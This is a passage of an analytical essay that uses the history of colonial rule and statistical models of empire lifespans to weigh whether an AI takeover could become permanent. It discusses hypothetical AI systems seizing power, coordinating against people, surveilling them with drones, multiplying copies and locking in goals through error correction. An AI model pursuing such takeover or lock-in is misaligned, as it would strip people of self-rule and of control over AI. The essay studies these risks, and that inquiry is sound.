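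Another problem is that democracy and wealth tended to go together. Portugal, the poorest of the main colonial powers in Africa and one of the least democratic, kept its colonies there longest. Gartzke and Rohner can point to its poverty, and Strang to its own people's lack of a real vote, so its case doesn't support one theory over the other.

Lee and Paine compared the same territories before and after independence, using data from 1941 to 1989, and scored each for democracy on a scale from 0 to 1. The average score rose from 0.151 five years before independence to 0.295 at independence, then fell slightly to 0.276 ten years later. Democracy rose even in small colonies that became independent mainly because larger neighbours had. This suggests that many colonial elections were part of how Europeans withdrew, which weakens the idea that colonial parliaments forced them out. It does not rule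 this out for India, where elections began decades earlier.

### Settlers who wanted land

None of these studies explains why the Aboriginal peoples of Australia got so much less than Nigerians did, although Britain ruled both. In a 2006 article, the Australian historian Patrick Wolfe traced the difference to what the colonizers wanted. Settlers wanted land and saw its inhabitants as an obstacle, while colonial officials and planters elsewhere needed the inhabitants to stay and work.

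Wolfe concluded that settler colonies tend to eliminate the people already living there. Killing was one way to do this, but removal to reserves, boarding schools and intermarriage could also reduce the number of people with a claim to the land. He argued that invasion is "a structure not an event", meaning that the pressure continues long after the fighting stops.

His most striking evidence is how Americans classified ancestry. White Americans counted anyone with a known African ancestor as Black, which under slavery gave owners more workers. But they treated Indigenous ancestry as something intermarriage diluted, which left fewer people with rights to land. An 1887 law divided many reservations into family plots and let the government sell the remaining land. Indigenous landholdings fell from about 138 million acres to 48 million by 1934.

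The historian Robin Kelley objected in 2017 that Wolfe's contrast leaves out much of Africa. White South Africans wanted both the land and African labour. Many settlers in Latin America also wanted both land and labour, and even in Australia, northern cattle stations relied on Aboriginal stockmen.

Settlers' needs could also change. Around the Great Lakes, French and British traders depended on Indigenous hunters. France and Britain each wanted Indigenous allies against the other, and Britain later wanted them against the United States. The Indigenous nations lost much of their bargaining power after 1815, when Britain and the United States had stopped fighting and farming mattered more than the fur trade.

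"Elimination" is also defined so broadly that it is hard to say what evidence would refute the thesis, since massacre, schooling and the recognition of land rights can all count. The Australian historian Tim Rowse has criticized the thesis for understating the differences between Indigenous peoples and between the policies they faced. Despite these objections, Wolfe's basic observation still holds as a tendency. Settlers who want land and don't need local labour have little reason to protect the inhabitants, and where the inhabitants are few, settlers can outnumber them within decades.

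### New Zealand, South Africa and Algeria

If that is right, colonized peoples should have failed to regain self-rule mainly where their rulers did not need them and they became a minority. Settlers arrived in large numbers in all three of these countries, so comparing them is a better test than comparing Australia with India.

| Place | What the colonizers wanted | The conquered people's share | Self-rule |
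|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Mainly land | About 3% in 1901 | Not regained |
| New Zealand | Mainly land | About 6% in 1896 | Not regained |
| South Africa | Land and labour | Africans about 67% in 1911 | Regained in 1994 |
| Algeria | Land and labour | About 90% in 1954 | Regained in 1962 |
| India | Taxes, soldiers and trade | Over 99% in 1931 | Regained in 1947 |
| Mexico | Labour, tribute and silver | About 60% in 1810 | Not regained |

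In New Zealand, Māori had both protections at first and then lost them. When Māori chiefs signed the Treaty of Waitangi with Britain in 1840, there were only about 2,000 settlers, who bought much of their food from Māori farmers. By the end of the 1850s the settlers were a majority and had their own farms. They wanted more land, and after war broke out in the 1860s the government confiscated over a million hectares. Māori had muskets, fortifications that British soldiers found very hard to storm, and a written treaty. These advantages probably explain why Māori kept more land and gained seats in parliament as early as 1867, but they did not restore self-rule.

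South Africa also fits, although recovery took much longer there than in most of Africa. Its mines and farms depended on African workers. From the 1970s the government tried to avoid the consequences of a Black majority by declaring parts of the country independent "homelands" and taking South African citizenship from millions of people, even though the economy still relied on their labor. No other state recognized the homelands. Strikes, unrest and sanctions made white rule steadily more expensive, and the majority voted it out in 1994.

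The earlier history of the San and the Xhosa in the same country is stronger evidence. The San, who hunted and gathered in the Cape interior, were few, and Dutch-speaking farmers wanted their land and water. In the eighteenth century, mounted parties of farmers killed many San men and took women and children as forced labourers. San societies there had largely disappeared by the late nineteenth century. The Xhosa, who farmed in much larger numbers farther east, lost their land in a series of wars but remained numerous, and mine owners and farmers came to need their labour. Both peoples faced colonists from the same colony, so differences between colonial powers cannot explain the contrast.

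Algeria was the hardest place for an empire to give up. *Europe, the War, and the Colonial World* describes it as France's one substantial settler territory and constitutionally part of France. In 1940 British generals discussed sending Charles de Gaulle's supporters there so that he could announce the reconquest of France from "home soil". The French conquest after 1830, together with famine and disease, may have reduced the Algerian population by a third by the early 1870s. But the population recovered, and by 1954 about nine million Muslim Algerians lived alongside a million Europeans.

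By 1960 the French army had badly weakened the guerrillas inside Algeria, but France still left two years later. De Gaulle had decided that the war was not worth continuing and that France would not absorb nine million Algerians as equal citizens. Settlers and some generals tried to stop him and failed, because they depended on an army that took its orders from the government in Paris. Most of the Europeans left within months.

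### Why a majority was not enough in Spanish America

Mexico is the exception in the table, and Peru, Bolivia and Guatemala resemble it. Spaniards needed Indigenous labour and Indigenous people were most of the population, but Indigenous self-rule did not return. Being needed and being the majority therefore do not guarantee recovery, though it is hard to find a conquered people who had neither advantage and later regained a state of their own.

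Timing explains part of the difference. Spain lost its mainland colonies in the 1820s, when hardly any government let all its people vote, and literacy rules later kept most Indigenous people from voting in several republics. India and most of Africa became independent after 1945, when a new government without broad local support would have had trouble winning recognition. Many people in Spanish America also stopped identifying as Indigenous, which turned an Indigenous majority in the 1810 figures into a minority in later ones.

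The creoles also had nowhere to withdraw to. A government in London or Paris could give up a colony that was no longer worth the trouble, and its voters would lose little. The landowners who ruled Guatemala would have lost their homes and estates, and after independence no government in Europe could overrule them. White South Africans were in a similar position and kept power for 84 years after Britain united the country under their rule in 1910. They gave up power to a majority that had unions, a national party and foreign support, none of which the Nahua had in 1821.

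## What the record of past empires can show about permanent control

The Oman Observer column about an "AI empire" argued that every past empire has ended, so the next one will probably end too, whoever runs it. This argument for optimism does not depend on why colonial rule ended, which historians may never agree on. How strongly the record of fallen empires counts against permanent control depends on how a regime's risk of collapse changes with age, which several researchers have tried to measure.

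### How long empires have lasted

In *The Life-Spans of Empires* (2011), the complexity scientist Samuel Arbesman examined 41 empires that existed between 3000 BCE and 600 CE. Their lifetimes fit an exponential distribution with a mean of about 220 years. In his data, reprinted in Discover's *The fall of empires as an exponential distribution*, just over half of the empires lasted 130 years or less, but Parthia lasted 700 and Elam, in what is now south-western Iran, lasted 1,000.

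The shape of the curve matters more here than the average. A hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that a regime ends, given that it has lasted so far. For people, the equivalent risk of dying rises with age, roughly doubling every six or seven years, according to a press release from Washington State University. An exponential curve implies a constant hazard rate. If Arbesman is right, an empire that had lasted 300 years was as likely to fall in the next decade as one that had lasted 30.

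Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, also found that the lifetimes of 168 empires spanning five thousand years roughly follow an exponential curve, which would mean that an empire's risk of ending doesn't depend on its age. He counted only polities that ruled at least one other, so his data are fairly relevant to subjugation. The mean lifetime was 298 years and the median 210, close to the 207 that an exponential curve with that mean would give. A statistical test showed no significant departure from the curve, but the test was lenient because Ciliberti took the curve's mean from the same data. He suggests that empires don't get safer with age because their competitors keep adapting too.

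By contrast, *The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2023) found that a premodern state's risk of ending rose steeply over its first two centuries and then levelled off. *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (Resilience, 2024) reports that this pattern appeared in databases of 324 states and 291 polities. *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes*, by Luke Kemp and his co-authors, reports that it also held when dynasties were excluded. Scheffer and his colleagues suggest environmental damage, growing inequality and increasing complexity as possible reasons. However, *The Pattern of Agrarian Civilization Survivorship and Its Consequences* finds a constant risk in an earlier, smaller dataset of Kemp's.

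The larger databases are better evidence, but part of the rise in risk with age may not be real. A state that fell after ten years left fewer monuments and documents than one that lasted two hundred. If the databases miss many short-lived states, young states will look safer than they were.

None of the studies found that a regime's risk of ending fell towards zero as it aged, which matters more for permanent control than this disagreement does. But the evidence about old regimes is thin, since only four of Arbesman's 41 empires lasted 500 years or more.

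An average over thousands of years also hides large swings, such as the roughly thirtyfold increase after 1945 in the rate at which European colonial rule ended. Empires also did not always shrink before they collapsed. Ciliberti estimated each empire's size by counting the modern countries it covered, and found that empires lasting less than three centuries typically stayed at their maximum size until they ended.

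### What permanence would require

Arbesman's mean corresponds to a hazard of about 0.46 a century. At a constant hazard *h*, the share of regimes still standing after *t* centuries is

*S*(*t*) = *e*^(−*ht*)

With *h* = 0.46, about 63% of the remaining regimes survive each century. About 40% last 200 years, 10% last 500 and 1% last 1,000, and all of them end eventually. All regimes also end eventually if the hazard rises and then levels off.

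Control can be permanent only if the hazard falls fast enough. If it starts at 0.46 a century and decays exponentially at a rate *k*, the total hazard over the whole future is 0.46/*k*. That total is finite, so some regimes never end, and their share is *e*^(−0.46/*k*). If *k* is also 0.46 a century, the share is *e*^(−1), or 37%.

| Decay rate per century | Time for the hazard to halve | Regimes that never end |
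|---|---|---|
| 0 | Never halves | None |
| 0.046 | 1,500 years | 0.005% |
| 0.23 | 300 years | 14% |
| 0.46 | 150 years | 37% |
| 0.92 | 75 years | 61% |

These decay rates are illustrative. Nobody has measured one for any real kind of regime, and the studies above show no sign that the hazard declines over time. The table shows that the answer depends heavily on the rate chosen. Permanent control is very rare if the hazard halves every 1,500 years, but it is the usual outcome if the hazard halves every 75 years.

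A falling hazard does not guarantee permanence. Lindy's law is the idea that the longer something non-perishable has lasted, the longer its expected remaining life. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a paper about how long signs of alien technology might persist, shows that if expected remaining life is always a fixed multiple *a* of current age, lifetimes follow a power law and the hazard at age *t* is (1 + *a*)/(*at*).

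In the simplest case, *a* = 1, a regime that has lasted 100 years can expect to last 100 more. The hazard is 2 per century at age 100 and falls to 0.2 at age 1,000. Of the regimes that reach 100 years, only 1% reach 1,000 and 0.01% reach 10,000. Regimes keep getting safer as they age, but the hazard falls too slowly for any to be permanent. Someone who argues that an AI regime would become more secure with time therefore needs to say how quickly its hazard would fall.

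The same arithmetic shows why five centuries of subjugation cannot establish that it is permanent. The Nahua have gone that long without a state of their own. With a constant hazard of 0.46, 10% of such cases would last 500 years, compared with 41% under the hazard that halves every 150 years. Such a long period is therefore about four times as likely under the second model, which is weak evidence for it. An observer who had given that model a 1% probability and the constant hazard 99% should now give it about 4%.

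### Recovery or disappearance first

The end of a regime helps a conquered people only if that people still exists. Suppose a people has a hazard of 0.46 a century of recovering self-rule and a separate hazard of 0.23 a century of disappearing. The chance that recovery comes first is

0.46 ÷ (0.46 + 0.23) = 2/3

Two-thirds of subjugated peoples recover, and the other third disappear before their rulers do. The second hazard and the decay rates are illustrative, not estimates.

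A recovery hazard of 0.46 is generous because it is based on when empires ended, and an empire can end without freeing anyone. If only half of the collapses brought self-rule and the rest brought new masters, the recovery hazard would drop to 0.23, and a subjugated people would be as likely to disappear first as to recover first. If the recovery hazard instead started at 0.46 and halved every 150 years, while the risk of disappearing stayed constant, 46% of subjugated peoples would recover before disappearing.

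For real peoples, the risk of disappearing changed over time. Taíno society ended within about half a century of Columbus's arrival, long before Spain left the Caribbean. The peoples of central Mexico were probably in most danger during the first century or so, and their risk fell once their numbers began to grow. A people that survives the early decades can wait much longer for its rulers to weaken.

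### What counts as the end of an empire

The databases record changes of government, many of which meant little to the people at the bottom. In *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset*, Kemp (2024) explains that an "end" can mean anything from the collapse of a whole society to a change of ruling elite. One of his examples is Rome's change from republic to empire. The Greeks, whom Rome had conquered under the republic, remained under Roman rule after that change.

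The First Mexican Empire, which creoles founded after independence from Spain, lasted from 1821 to 1823 and is one of the shortest-lived in Ciliberti's data. A creole-led republic replaced it. Its fall counts as much as any other in the statistics, but it did nothing to restore Nahua self-rule.

In *Size and Duration of Empires* (1978), part of the source for Arbesman's data, Taagepera had to decide whether the Hyksos were foreign rulers of Egypt or had assimilated. The Hyksos, whose base was in Syria, conquered Egypt in about 1650 BCE and gradually adopted its culture. The Egyptian ruler Ahmose drove them out in about 1570. Taagepera asked whether this was a war of national liberation or one dynasty evicting another. He counted the Hyksos as foreign because some of their power still seemed to lie outside Egypt. If he had counted them as assimilated, two Egyptian empires might have become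 a single one of record length.

Subjugation can also end through assimilation, without a revolt or a withdrawal. If the conquerors adopt the language of the conquered and marry into their families, after enough generations there may be no outsiders left to remove.

The numbers also depend on how an empire's lifespan is defined. Taagepera "rather arbitrarily" treated an empire as finished when a breakdown lasted more than 30% of its previous life. Arbesman's data give the New Assyrian Empire 70 years, though Taagepera's own table has it beginning around 900 BCE and falling in 608 BCE. The shorter figure seems to cover only the years when the empire was near its full size, and some subject peoples lived under Assyria for much longer.

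Elam lasts 1,000 years in Arbesman's data and about 2,000 in Ciliberti's, and Kemp leaves it out because its dates or its status as a state are too uncertain. Dropping Elam lowers the average of Arbesman's 41 lifetimes by about 20 years. The data still support the general finding that most empires lasted a few centuries at most, but they are a poor basis for precise claims about the rare ones that lasted longest.

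Collapse sometimes benefited the ruled. Many premodern states were predatory, and Resilience notes that most people could end up more prosperous after one fell. Perhaps more often, a conqueror took over. Taagepera observes that new entities with different names and ethnic identities tended to replace fallen empires. A subject people would then have to wait for the new power to fall as well.

### What "every past empire" leaves out

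A record of past empires includes only those that have ended. This selection matters little for the ancient world, whose large empires are all gone, but it matters more for recent conquests. *Empires* (Taagepera and Nemčok, 2024) treats Rome, the Ottomans and Qing China as completed life cycles, but Russia and the United States as incomplete ones. Both states still govern peoples they conquered, such as the Comanche in the United States. Becker's list of now-independent countries similarly leaves out conquered peoples who have not become independent.

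The records also cover large states better than small peoples. Taagepera included only entities about which enough was known, and MOROS excludes city-states and peoples without a state. The Beothuk would not qualify for either, though we know about them because colonists wrote about them. A people that vanished before anyone described it is missing from every count, so the known cases probably overstate how often conquered peoples survive.

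Suppose the evidence had none of these problems, and the 41 empires were independent cases drawn at random from all possible regimes. If none proved permanent, the true share of permanent regimes could still be as high as 7% (a 95% upper limit). For 168 empires, the limit would be just under 2%. Limits this low would justify confidence that an ordinary new empire will fall.

But the cases are not independent. Persia conquered Lydia in 546 BCE, Babylon in 539 and Egypt in 525, so one power accounts for three of Arbesman's 41 endings. Similarly, the two world wars account for the end of colonial rule in dozens of modern colonies. If the 41 empires counted as only ten independent cases, a number chosen for illustration, the upper limit would rise from 7% to 26%.

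More important, all the rulers and rivals in the data were human. *Theories and Models*, a chapter on predicting societal collapse, questions a similar step in the "doomsday argument", which projects humanity's future lifespan from its past one. The argument assumes that some regularity governs both and that the present is not special, but recent changes in population and technology cast doubt on both assumptions. An AI takeover would be a larger change than any of those. A list of human empires cannot rule out a lower hazard under AI rulers that had no rivals or did not need their subjects.

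The number of potential rivals has been falling even without AI. Taagepera (1997), in *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities*, calculated an "effective number" of separate political entities, weighted by their size. Measured by area, it fell from nearly a million to 24 over five thousand years. If the trend continues, it points towards a single world polity. Ciliberti's explanation for the constant hazard depends on competition between neighbours, and a world state would have none. But Kemp told NZCity that empires of more than a million square kilometres lasted only 155 years on average, so great size has not brought safety so far. All of those empires still had neighbours, so their average lifespan is limited evidence about how long a ruler of the whole world would last.

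### Arguing from analogy

Learning about AI from empires is a form of reference-class reasoning, estimating the chance of something new from how often similar things have happened. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, makes a good case for it. Psychologists have found that forecasts based on comparable past cases are usually more realistic than those based on the details of the new case, even though they often feel wrong. Historical cases can also test general claims. For example, if any intelligent agent tends to seek power and resources, existing ones should show that tendency.

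The usual objection is that the conclusion depends on the choice of comparison, so two people can keep citing rival reference classes without settling anything. Freitas-Groff calls this "reference-class tennis". His own results show that the problem is serious, because his estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 across classes as different as the arrival of more intelligent species and recalls of faulty cars. He replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that it helps to know which class a high or low estimate depends on. None of his classes consists of empires or conquests.

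The choice of comparison can reverse the conclusion about whether control can be permanent. An optimist can compare AI systems with emperors, who always fell, while a pessimist can compare them with humans, and humanity with other animals, none of which has ever taken power back from us. To settle this, the two sides need to argue about which features of these cases produced the outcome, rather than count more examples. One such feature is whether the weaker side could learn the stronger side's methods, as the Mapuche did with cavalry.

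Even empires may differ too much to be treated as one class. Ciliberti reports the historian Susan Reynolds's warning that the word "empire" covers such different arrangements that it encourages false analogies. Rome, the Mongols and Britain had few meaningful features in common. Individual cases can still disprove general claims. One conquest by a small force shows that small forces can conquer, and one recovery after centuries of foreign rule shows that long subjugation isn't always permanent. But we can't use such cases to estimate how likely AI is to take control or to keep it permanently.

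### A catalogue that stops at the conquest

*Precedents for the Unprecedented*, published on the discussion site LessWrong in January 2026, gathers historical and biological precedents for thirteen risks from artificial superintelligence. The first risk is that a more capable newcomer takes over and locks in its control. Eight of the examples for this risk are the conquests of Australia, the Aztecs, the Incas, Portugal's overseas territories, the lands the Normans took, Africa, Ming China and India.

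None of those eight entries mentions whether or how the conquerors' rule ended. The entry on China describes how the Manchus, invited in as allies against rebels, founded the Qing dynasty and made the old regime "impossible to restore". The Ming dynasty never returned, but the Qing fell in 1912, after 268 years in Beijing. In England, the Normans' descendants became English. India, like nearly all of Africa, has regained self-rule. Besides Australia, the cases that still support lock-in are Mexico, Peru and Portuguese Brazil, and Spain and Portugal lost control of those three as well.

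Another entry in the same group covers the German Empire, which Otto von Bismarck created in 1871. The essay says it reshaped Europe "in ways no coalition could easily reverse". The empire lasted 47 years, until a coalition defeated it in 1918 in a war that killed millions.

The essay does mention some reversals elsewhere. It says that a huge coalition finally dislodged Napoleon, and that an Ottoman sultan destroyed the Janissaries, the soldiers who had dominated his predecessors. But it concludes that the losers in such cases had "very little room to recover", and it never compares how often they recovered with how often they did not.

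Collecting only disasters is enough to show that a kind of disaster can happen, which is all the essay needs for most of the thirteen risks. A claim that control becomes permanent also needs evidence of what happened afterwards. Optimists make a similar mistake when they list fallen empires without asking who took over.

Long lists of precedents are also hard to check. One of the essay's examples is the story of a Soviet factory that met its production target by making a few giant, useless nails. A commenter traced it to a 1954 cartoon in a satirical magazine.

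Another commenter objected that the essay left out the many occasions when organisms and societies fought off similar threats, and argued that the precedents show little unless those defences would fail against superintelligence. Someone who replied agreed that including successful defences would have made the essay stronger. Haiti would be an obvious example, but the essay describes it only as a warning about hired soldiers. Napoleon sent Polish troops to help put down the slave revolt there, and some of them joined the rebels.

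## Which conditions for recovery would be missing under AI rule

Napoleon relied on human soldiers, who can change sides, and some of his Polish troops in Haiti did. An AI ruler might fight and govern with machines instead. Premise 5 is that the conditions that helped end colonial rule would hold under such a ruler or, in the pessimist's version, that they would not.

Whether most of the six conditions would be missing depends on when the takeover happens. AI systems that seized power while they still relied on human workers would be in much the same position as Spain in Peru. Every colonial government had the weakness of relying on human workers, but AI systems that could already run everything themselves would not.

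### Rulers that need no workers

*Gradual Disempowerment* makes the fullest case that the first condition, the rulers' need for the ruled, would fail. It describes how people keep economies and governments working in their interest. They do this deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott, but they also have influence without trying, because firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers. Labour has received around 60% of American GDP for over a century. If AI systems did nearly all the work, most people would lose their wages and much of their influence as customers. A state that lived on taxes from AI profits would have little reason to listen to its citizens. This could happen without any AI system trying to seize power.

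Colonial history supports the basic mechanism. Māori lost much of their bargaining power once settlers no longer had to buy food from them.

The paper's claim that the loss would be permanent is less convincing. In its milder scenario, people live comfortably on investments or state payments while machines make more and more of the decisions. People who still had property and votes could in principle use them to reverse course, but whether that would work depends on who controlled the courts and the police. Indigenous Americans owned land too, but after 1887 they lost most of what they had left under laws made by other people.

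Bales gives two reasons why an AI system might want power over people: to use their labour and to stop them from threatening it. Both apply only in what he calls a "Goldilocks zone", where the system is strong enough to dominate people but still has something to gain or fear from them. He suggests that a system that became much stronger might lose interest in people and leave them alone, particularly if its goals were modest. Subjugation would then end because the ruler had stopped needing its subjects, whereas in most colonies the rulers' need for their subjects helped to end it.

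The Beothuk are a reason to doubt that people would be safe under a ruler indifferent to them. Settlers did not need the Beothuk and had little to fear from them, but took their coast anyway. Such a ruler is safe only if it does not want the same land and resources as its subjects.

### How far AI systems depend on people now

Current AI systems depend on people for almost everything that happens outside a computer. People build the power stations, mine the metals and run the chip factories. The dependence is shrinking quickly in AI research, where companies have better measurements of it.

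OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) covers the research tasks that its staff hand to AI agents, systems that work on their own. The agents' estimated success rate without help rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The rate rose from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Results varied widely by type of task. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for running finished models.

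The mix of tasks changed during those months, so staff may also have become better at choosing what to delegate. The researchers OpenAI interviewed criticized the agents' judgement. They said people came up with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, one of the company's leading models, but that its coding agent had helped produce key insights for the next version.

Anthropic, a rival company, uses a different measure. The Rundown AI reports that Anthropic's model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. Claude itself supplied some of the ratings, so the figure is less reliable than it seems.

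METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, had unusual access to Anthropic's data. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that the company's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR thought that help from AI probably explained most of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

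These figures describe people doing research faster with AI tools, which is still some way from AI doing research without people. In June, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. Anthropic has since released stronger models.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that popular forecasts greatly overstate how independent AI systems are. He compared how long a task AI can complete 80% of the time according to benchmarks with what companies observe in their own work. The benchmark estimates were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. This is a good reason not to use a benchmark chart to predict the date of full automation. But AI still seems to be becoming more independent, since OpenAI's own success rate on the two-to-four-hour tasks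 doubled in seven months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that these abilities are getting harder to measure, so outsiders might not notice promptly when AI stopped depending on people.

For now, the main protection is that the systems' capabilities are limited. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning goals or behaviour that their developers did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR in October, they thought the claim was probably right as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to safeguards or to training meant to align the models. They had only Anthropic's internal report, so they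 were assessing one company's case and not carrying out a full investigation.

A margin of safety that depends on AI's limited abilities shrinks as those abilities grow. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

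People at AI companies can still use AI research's dependence on human staff. While that dependence lasts, a slowdown needs only human agreement. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called in September for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules.

### Copies and majorities

Indians and Black South Africans outnumbered their rulers by so much that no foreign or settler minority could replace them. Software can multiply much faster than settlers. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky imagined the first AI system able to do roughly any intellectual work a person can do from a computer. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it, so he estimated that the computers used for training could then run several hundred million copies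 for a year each, equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population.

The number of copies is the total computation used in training, *C*, divided by what one copy uses in a year:

*N* = *C* / (*r* × 3.15 × 10⁷)

Here *r* is the number of operations per second that one copy needs, and 3.15 × 10⁷ is the number of seconds in a year. If, for illustration, *C* is 10³⁰ operations and *r* is 10¹⁴, there would be about 320 million copies. If each copy needed a hundred times as much computation, there would be only 3.2 million. If the 320 million copies doubled every year, they would outnumber 8.2 billion people in a little under five years. Settlers in New Zealand took almost two decades to outnumber a Māori population of well under 100,000.

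Karnofsky argues that AI systems this numerous could be dangerous without being cleverer than people, if they worked together. That is a fair reply to the view that only a superintelligence could threaten human control. But unlike a settler, a copy occupies no land, cannot repair a power line by itself, and stops running if its data centre loses electricity. A hundred million copies with few robots would have to govern through human intermediaries, as Britain's 1,200 administrators did in tropical Africa. Their numbers would matter much more once robots could do the physical work.

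Numbers also helped colonized peoples because most of the world came to accept that majorities should govern. An AI ruler might not accept that principle, or might use it against people. Bales notes that if AI systems had moral status and outnumbered humans, it might be just for them to have more influence, although this would be no reason to create such a society.

### Whether people could learn the rulers' methods

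Colonial governments could not stop their subjects from acquiring horses, rifles and books, because they could not watch everyone or control every trader. Ajeya Cotra argued in a 2022 essay that the easiest route to very powerful AI probably leads to AI takeover unless developers take specific countermeasures. In an online discussion of the essay, one participant suggested that AI rulers could control people more closely than colonial governments did, by assigning many small police drones to every person and building controls into all computers and robots. In this scenario, the policing would use only a tiny part of the Solar System's resources, and people could live in great luxury.

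Cotra doubted that the rulers would have to ban computers, because they would have vastly more computing power and could easily defeat any AI system that people trained with what was left. Another participant was less sure, and thought that over an immensely long time someone might work out in their head how to build an AI system, share the idea, and find a place to run it that the drones had missed.

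That objection somewhat weakens the claim that control would last forever, but it gives little reason to expect control to end within centuries. It also assumes a ruler with surveillance that nobody has yet built. The more practical question is whether people could catch up before a ruler had such surveillance.

People would start with one great advantage over the Incas, who had never seen a horse or a gun. Humans invented AI, and many thousands of them know how to build it. Bales expects that people under attack would use whatever AI systems they still controlled, and that even inferior ones might narrow the gap. But the equipment is much easier to guard than the knowledge. The Mapuche's horses could breed by themselves on open grassland, whereas the most advanced chips come from a handful of huge factories. A ruler that controlled those factories could deny people the chips without having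 to restrict what they know about AI.

### Rival AI systems

Strang's evidence suggests that decolonization had causes outside the colonies, and rivalry between powers was one of the most important. AI rulers might have rivals too. Bales considers a world in which several AI systems compete and none can overpower the rest. People might then ally with some systems against others. Attacking them would be a serious risk, so a system might prefer to trade for what it wanted. The Indigenous nations of the Great Lakes once had this kind of bargaining power.

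Cold Takes gives the opposing case. Karnofsky argues that if AI systems have goals different from ours and are willing to coordinate, a balance of power among them does not help, because the outcome depends on the strength of all the AI systems together against that of all the people. European states did something similar at the Berlin conference of 1884–85, when they agreed on rules for claiming African territory without inviting any African rulers. They remained rivals and were at war with one another thirty years later, but by then they had taken most of the continent.

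How much people would gain from competition among AI systems depends largely on what they could offer an ally. Cortés needed Tlaxcala because it had tens of thousands of soldiers and he had hundreds. An AI system that could build its own army would gain little from a human one. The fourth condition therefore partly depends on the first, because competition among AI systems would be most useful to people while those systems still needed human workers, soldiers or permission. AI systems might also find it easier to make binding agreements with one another than with people, though nobody knows whether they would.

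Trade is not clearly a reason to prefer a world of many AI systems either. Bales cites economic research suggesting that trade between two countries makes war between them less likely, but that trade with many other partners can make it more likely, because the two then depend less on each other. On that reasoning, trade would protect people best if there were only one advanced AI system, but then they would have no other system to turn to.

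### AI systems that object

Las Casas could change Spanish law because he was a Spaniard whom the court would listen to. An AI ruler might have something like objectors within its own ranks, since developers train AI systems on human writing and then reward them for behaving well. Tom Davidson makes a hopeful version of this argument in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, where he expects future systems to live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person would. He points out that evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty, whereas developers try to reward AI systems for honesty and kindness, and can monitor them far more closely than any society monitors its members.

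But an AI system that seized power would not be an average one, as Davidson discusses at length. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose people's moral quality follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. AI systems have a better mean of 1, but a standard deviation of 2 because we know less about them. If only those below −1 would seize power, 16% of each group would do so, and their average scores would be about −1.5 for people and −2 for AI systems. The AI systems that seized power would therefore be worse than the people who did, even though AI systems are better on average.

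Davidson answers that an AI's willingness to seize power is better evidence of whether it accepts limits and correction than of what it would do with the power. Its training could have failed to make it accept limits and correction but partly succeeded in teaching it to use power well. He also thinks human dictators tend to be unusually bad people and are more capable of sadism and revenge than an AI. On balance, he leans towards thinking an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one.

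The weakest part of this argument, as Davidson acknowledges, is that future systems may learn mostly from automated tasks such as programming, where they are rewarded for getting the job done. The resulting drives might have little to do with kindness, and a system that pursued them on a large scale could leave a future of almost no value to people. Davidson still expects AI goals to be recognizable to humans, because he thinks people and machines pick out the same broad concepts in the world, but others expect the goals to be alien. The good behavior of current systems cannot settle this disagreement, because those systems have never had the chance to rule.

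The argument is also about how well people would live under AI rule, which is different from whether they could end it. A kind ruler could be as hard to remove as a cruel one. Dissent among the ruling systems would help with recovery only if some of them valued human self-rule itself, as Las Casas did when he argued for restoring the Inca ruler at Vilcabamba. Bales allows for a similar possibility in a footnote, where systems that cared about people set up institutions to restrain those that did not.

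Such a dispute requires AI systems that differ from one another. If the rulers were all copies of a single model, they would probably agree about most things, including whether to give power back. Human moral ideas also did not guarantee that subjugated peoples were treated well in the past. The conquistadors were Christians, and AI systems are now trained on writings that include their justifications as well as Las Casas's objections.

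### Rulers that do not die

Each generation of colonial officials had to decide again to keep the empire, and eventually one decided not to. *AGI and Lock-In* (Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, 2022) argues that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work) could prevent this kind of change. It would be possible to store a detailed set of goals digitally and build institutions that competently pursued them for millions of years, perhaps trillions. The goals could belong to an AI system or a human dictator, so a dictator's death would matter less than it does now.

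The technical part of the argument relies on error correction. Suppose an institution keeps three copies of its goals, and each has a 1% chance of becoming corrupted in a given year. At the end of the year it compares them and restores any copy that the other two outvote. The goals are in danger only if at least two copies fail in the same year:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

That is about 3 in 10,000. With nine copies, the chance that a majority fail is about 1 in 80 million a year. Keeping the copies far apart protects them against fires and earthquakes. But the calculation assumes the copies fail independently, and a hidden software flaw could affect every copy at once.

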